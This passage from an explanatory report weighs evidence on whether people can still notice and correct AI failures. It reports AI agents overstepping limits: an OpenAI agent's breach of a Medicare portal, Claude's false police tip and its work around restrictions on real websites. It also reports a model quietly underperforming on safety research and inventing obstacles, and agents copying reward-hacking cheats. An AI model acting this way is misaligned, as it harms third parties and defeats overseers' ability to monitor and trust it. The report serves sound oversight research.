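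None of these figures measures how often people use AI's work without checking it. A nurse who asks AI for a draft letter and rewrites half of it counts the same as a manager who forwards an AI's sales forecast unread. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks and have not spread much to how organisations work, which suggests that most firms could still go back to working without AI fairly easily. Most people who use AI frequently also tell Gallup that it has not changed how much mental effort they make. That is slight evidence that they have not stopped thinking, though people are poor judges of how well they oversee AI.

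Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring unchecked work. It covers 998,481 individual actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, which leaves about 270,000 actions with no apparent human involvement. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) looked irreversible. The worrying actions are the irreversible ones with no human involvement, but their number can't be calculated from these percentages.

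People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a mistake would be hardest to spot. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, also set them harder tasks.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, as the comparison of oversight measures showed. The more frequent interruptions are less reassuring because many had nothing to do with catching an error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

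Some evidence from Anthropic's staff points the other way. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have intervened less because the AI had improved or because they had become careless, but the better results make the first explanation more likely. Even so, a successful session can leave a fault that surfaces months later.

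The study cannot show how much work goes unchecked, because Claude did the classifying, it covers only Anthropic's customers, and the company cannot see whether someone reviews the finished work in another program.

### Do people notice when AI distorts their judgement?

*Who's in Charge?* looked for harm to users' judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It searched for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

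Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 conversations. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

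The study also found signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 720 conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In about 270, someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written, which they later regretted.

People who regretted a message had noticed the mistake and could apologise, but most of those who had adopted a false belief still believed it and so had no reason to correct it. Users rarely challenged the AI in either situation.

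The low rates count against any claim that ordinary chatbot use already distorts most people's judgement. They are probably underestimates, because the researchers could detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation to express it. Claude may also overlook the kind of flattery it tends to produce. The researchers found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

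Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated. This trend only weakly supports the worry, because the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. A study of single conversations also cannot show whether an institution could still change course, since an official might think clearly while working for a ministry that could no longer function without its AI.

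### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia tested whether institutions notice when an AI system does something it shouldn't. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next.

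| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
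| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Australia's own systems never detected the OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI discovered the breach while searching back through billions of test and training runs. The company said it had spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

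Unlike the postmasters, who knew that Horizon's figures were wrong, Services Australia did not know that anything had happened until the company responsible chose to disclose it. This supports the worry that people will no longer know what AI systems are doing.

But it is weak evidence that delegation was the reason the agent went unnoticed. Ordinary hackers can also go unnoticed for months, and the portal was old and poorly protected. The damage was also slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The staff confirmed the problem only four days after reading the email, and the minister asked for the data to be moved to a safer platform.

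### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

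Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and on 7 October told the police, who had not known about it. The police then found it in the website's records, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. A filter had marked it as spam, so no detective had seen it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that Anthropic ended the test process and added a check for future ones.

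Here too, the people who would have been harmed depended on the developer to discover the error. But an ordinary spam filter stopped the false tip before anyone knew that an AI was involved, and the police could confirm what had happened from the surviving record. The case is evidence that people are slow to notice such errors, but also that the errors need not build up as a result. If the tip had got past the filter, it could have taken up weeks of investigators' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

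### A model that quietly did worse work

OpenAI's report of 4 November 2026 is more troubling because it concerns research meant to keep AI under control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions in safety research and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the company's monitoring systems did not flag the behaviour.

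To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in a pair were technically identical, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, but their names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

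A researcher could easily miss a gap like that. Both percentages are low, so a poor result on any one task looks like ordinary difficulty. Even a researcher who suspected the gap would need to compare nearly 500 checklist items of each kind to have an 80% chance of a clear result.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about tasks that resembled something harmful, such as training another model to avoid monitoring, and did them badly without openly refusing. The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case where Astra's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Asking Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, so a manager who responded to weak results by asking for more care would have made them worse.

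People noticed a problem that the monitors had missed. One researcher's project made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly with a different model. Detecting the problem this way required someone with an idea of how fast the work should go and another model for comparison. OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August and had still not established the cause when it published its report 76 days later.

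This incident supports the argument better than any other from 2026. Automated checks failed in a field where people increasingly rely on them, and the output was disappointing rather than plainly wrong, which is harder to notice. Experienced staff could still catch the failure, and their employer listened to them.

### Can one uncorrected error spread?

If nobody catches an error, other AI agents may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents to report faulty tests and forbade them to cheat, for example by writing code that just produced the answer the faulty test expected. The results below are for one OpenAI model, which Vaid used in most of the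 experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat as well. A reviewer can therefore catch nearly every error and still fail to stop errors from spreading if others can still see the rejected work.

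The timing of warnings made a large difference. When an honest agent warned its team before the system had accepted or rejected the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted it. A note that an audit had overturned the acceptance helped only partly, reducing cheating from 96% to 68%.

In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at about 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

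Cheating does not always spread this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing a particular model may not reliably prevent copying, however, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Starting afresh helped more generally. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A new agent that received only its predecessor's notes had a 39% chance of cheating, not much higher than the 32% for one whose predecessor had never seen a cheat.

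These experiments support the claim that later work can build on an error and make it harder to correct. They cannot show how often this happens in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### How fast were the corrections, and who started them?

Anthropic began to review its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026. It soon found signs that Claude had reached the open internet during some of them, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incident dated from April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, as Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

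Stopping only the cybersecurity tests was not enough. When Anthropic extended its review to other kinds of evaluation, it found the false police tip and several cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. On 9 October, 11 weeks after the first stop, it announced that it was restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them. That is a sensible test, but it cannot show whether the tools would stop new kinds of failure.

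OpenAI made similar corrections. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused its staff's access to a model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and closer monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August.

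| Failure | Who noticed | Time to notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | OpenAI told the agency 29 days later |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | Anthropic told the police 9 days later |
| Claude's access to the internet in cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | About three months | Anthropic stopped the tests the same day |
| Astra's weak safety research | OpenAI's researchers | Unknown | The cause was still unknown 76 days later |

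In the first three cases, the companies took much longer to notice the problem than to act on it. This is partly encouraging, because better monitoring could remove much of the delay. But no customer depended on the tests and training runs that the companies were stopping, or on the model that Anthropic later delayed.

The US government showed that a state can also withdraw AI that people are already using. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. This counts against the idea that governments have already lost the power to stop AI companies. It is weaker evidence about whether they use that power to correct mistakes. The Information reported in November that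 the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order fixed anything. The 19-day withdrawal was also too short to show what would happen if a model were withdrawn permanently.

The clearest success came on 11 November 2026, when California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This was its second such pause of the year, so the first had not solved every problem with freeway driving.

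Conditions in California made the cars' mistakes unusually easy to correct. The mistakes happened on public roads, in at least one case in front of police officers. The regulator could act without Waymo's permission or software, and passengers could still travel with human drivers. None of these conditions would hold if an AI system gave a ministry subtly bad advice.

Even this correction could lead to more injuries, if the ban makes freeway passengers switch to cars with human drivers. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The switch would therefore be likely to increase injuries unless driverless cars are much more dangerous on freeways than on average.

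### Why are the November outages weak evidence?

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Some people still took the outages as a sign that society was losing control of its technology.

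Clusters like this also occur by chance. If major outages happened at random, once a week on average, the chance of at least one week in a year having five or more would be about one in six. At an average of two a week, it would be 94%. The cluster therefore means little unless we know how often such outages normally happen and which ones journalists would have counted.

One indirect link with AI is that organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws it has found, and a hurried repair can break something else. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such a repair. That fits the concern that AI creates work faster than people can handle it safely, but one case cannot establish a trend, and finding the flaws may have prevented worse outages. The outages did not show whether staff could carry on without their usual systems, which would have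 been better evidence.

### Does a rise in reported incidents mean that AI is getting worse?

The incidents that companies disclose are a biased sample of AI failures. Like a company's own count of AI sabotage, the number of public reports depends on how many failures developers detect, but it also depends on how many they disclose. Suppose developers always disclose half of the failures they detect. If failures fell from 100 to 60 a year while the share detected rose from 10% to 60%, disclosed failures would rise from five to 18 a year, even though AI had become more reliable.

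Developers started looking much harder in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new tool that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 records by the end of July and reported three incidents. It later scanned 481 million and reported four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Searching about 3,400 times as many records turned up only one more incident this serious. All four came from tests that the same outside partner had built, which suggests a local fault more than a general one. The wider review in October found a different set of less serious cases, so the total also depends on what reviewers look for.

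Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a developer that searches thoroughly for problems and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that does neither. The evidence can also exaggerate the danger, since some of these agents were tested without the safeguards that the public versions have.

The most important bias, though, makes incident reports understate the problem. People file these reports about events, such as a break-in or a false message. If officials in a ministry gradually stopped questioning an AI's advice, there would be no event to report. The argument about losing the ability to correct mistakes is mostly about such gradual changes, so a low number of reported incidents would be poor evidence against it.

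### What has nobody measured yet?

The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI work people rely on without anyone having checked it. Gallup knows how often employees use AI, and Anthropic can see when its customers approve an action, but neither can measure this. Researchers could take a random sample of a firm's finished reports or decisions and trace who checked each one and how.

No company has published multi-year data on how well its staff catch errors planted in their everyday work, with separate results for people who joined after AI arrived. Without such data, nobody can tell whether the skill losses seen in short experiments last or spread. OpenAI's comparison of matched tasks is a good model for part of such a study because it revealed a weakness that routine monitoring had missed, but it tested the AI, not the people who supervise it.

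There is also no public record of how long AI errors usually last. The dates of the Medicare breach are known in detail only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. Without similar dates for other errors, researchers cannot tell whether errors are taking longer to correct.

The evidence is thinnest on whether institutions can reverse a decision to rely on AI. Nobody has published how many AI systems turned out to be harmful and what share of those their owners withdrew. No hospital, bank or ministry has reported what happened when it switched off an AI system that its staff had relied on for years and asked them to do the work themselves.
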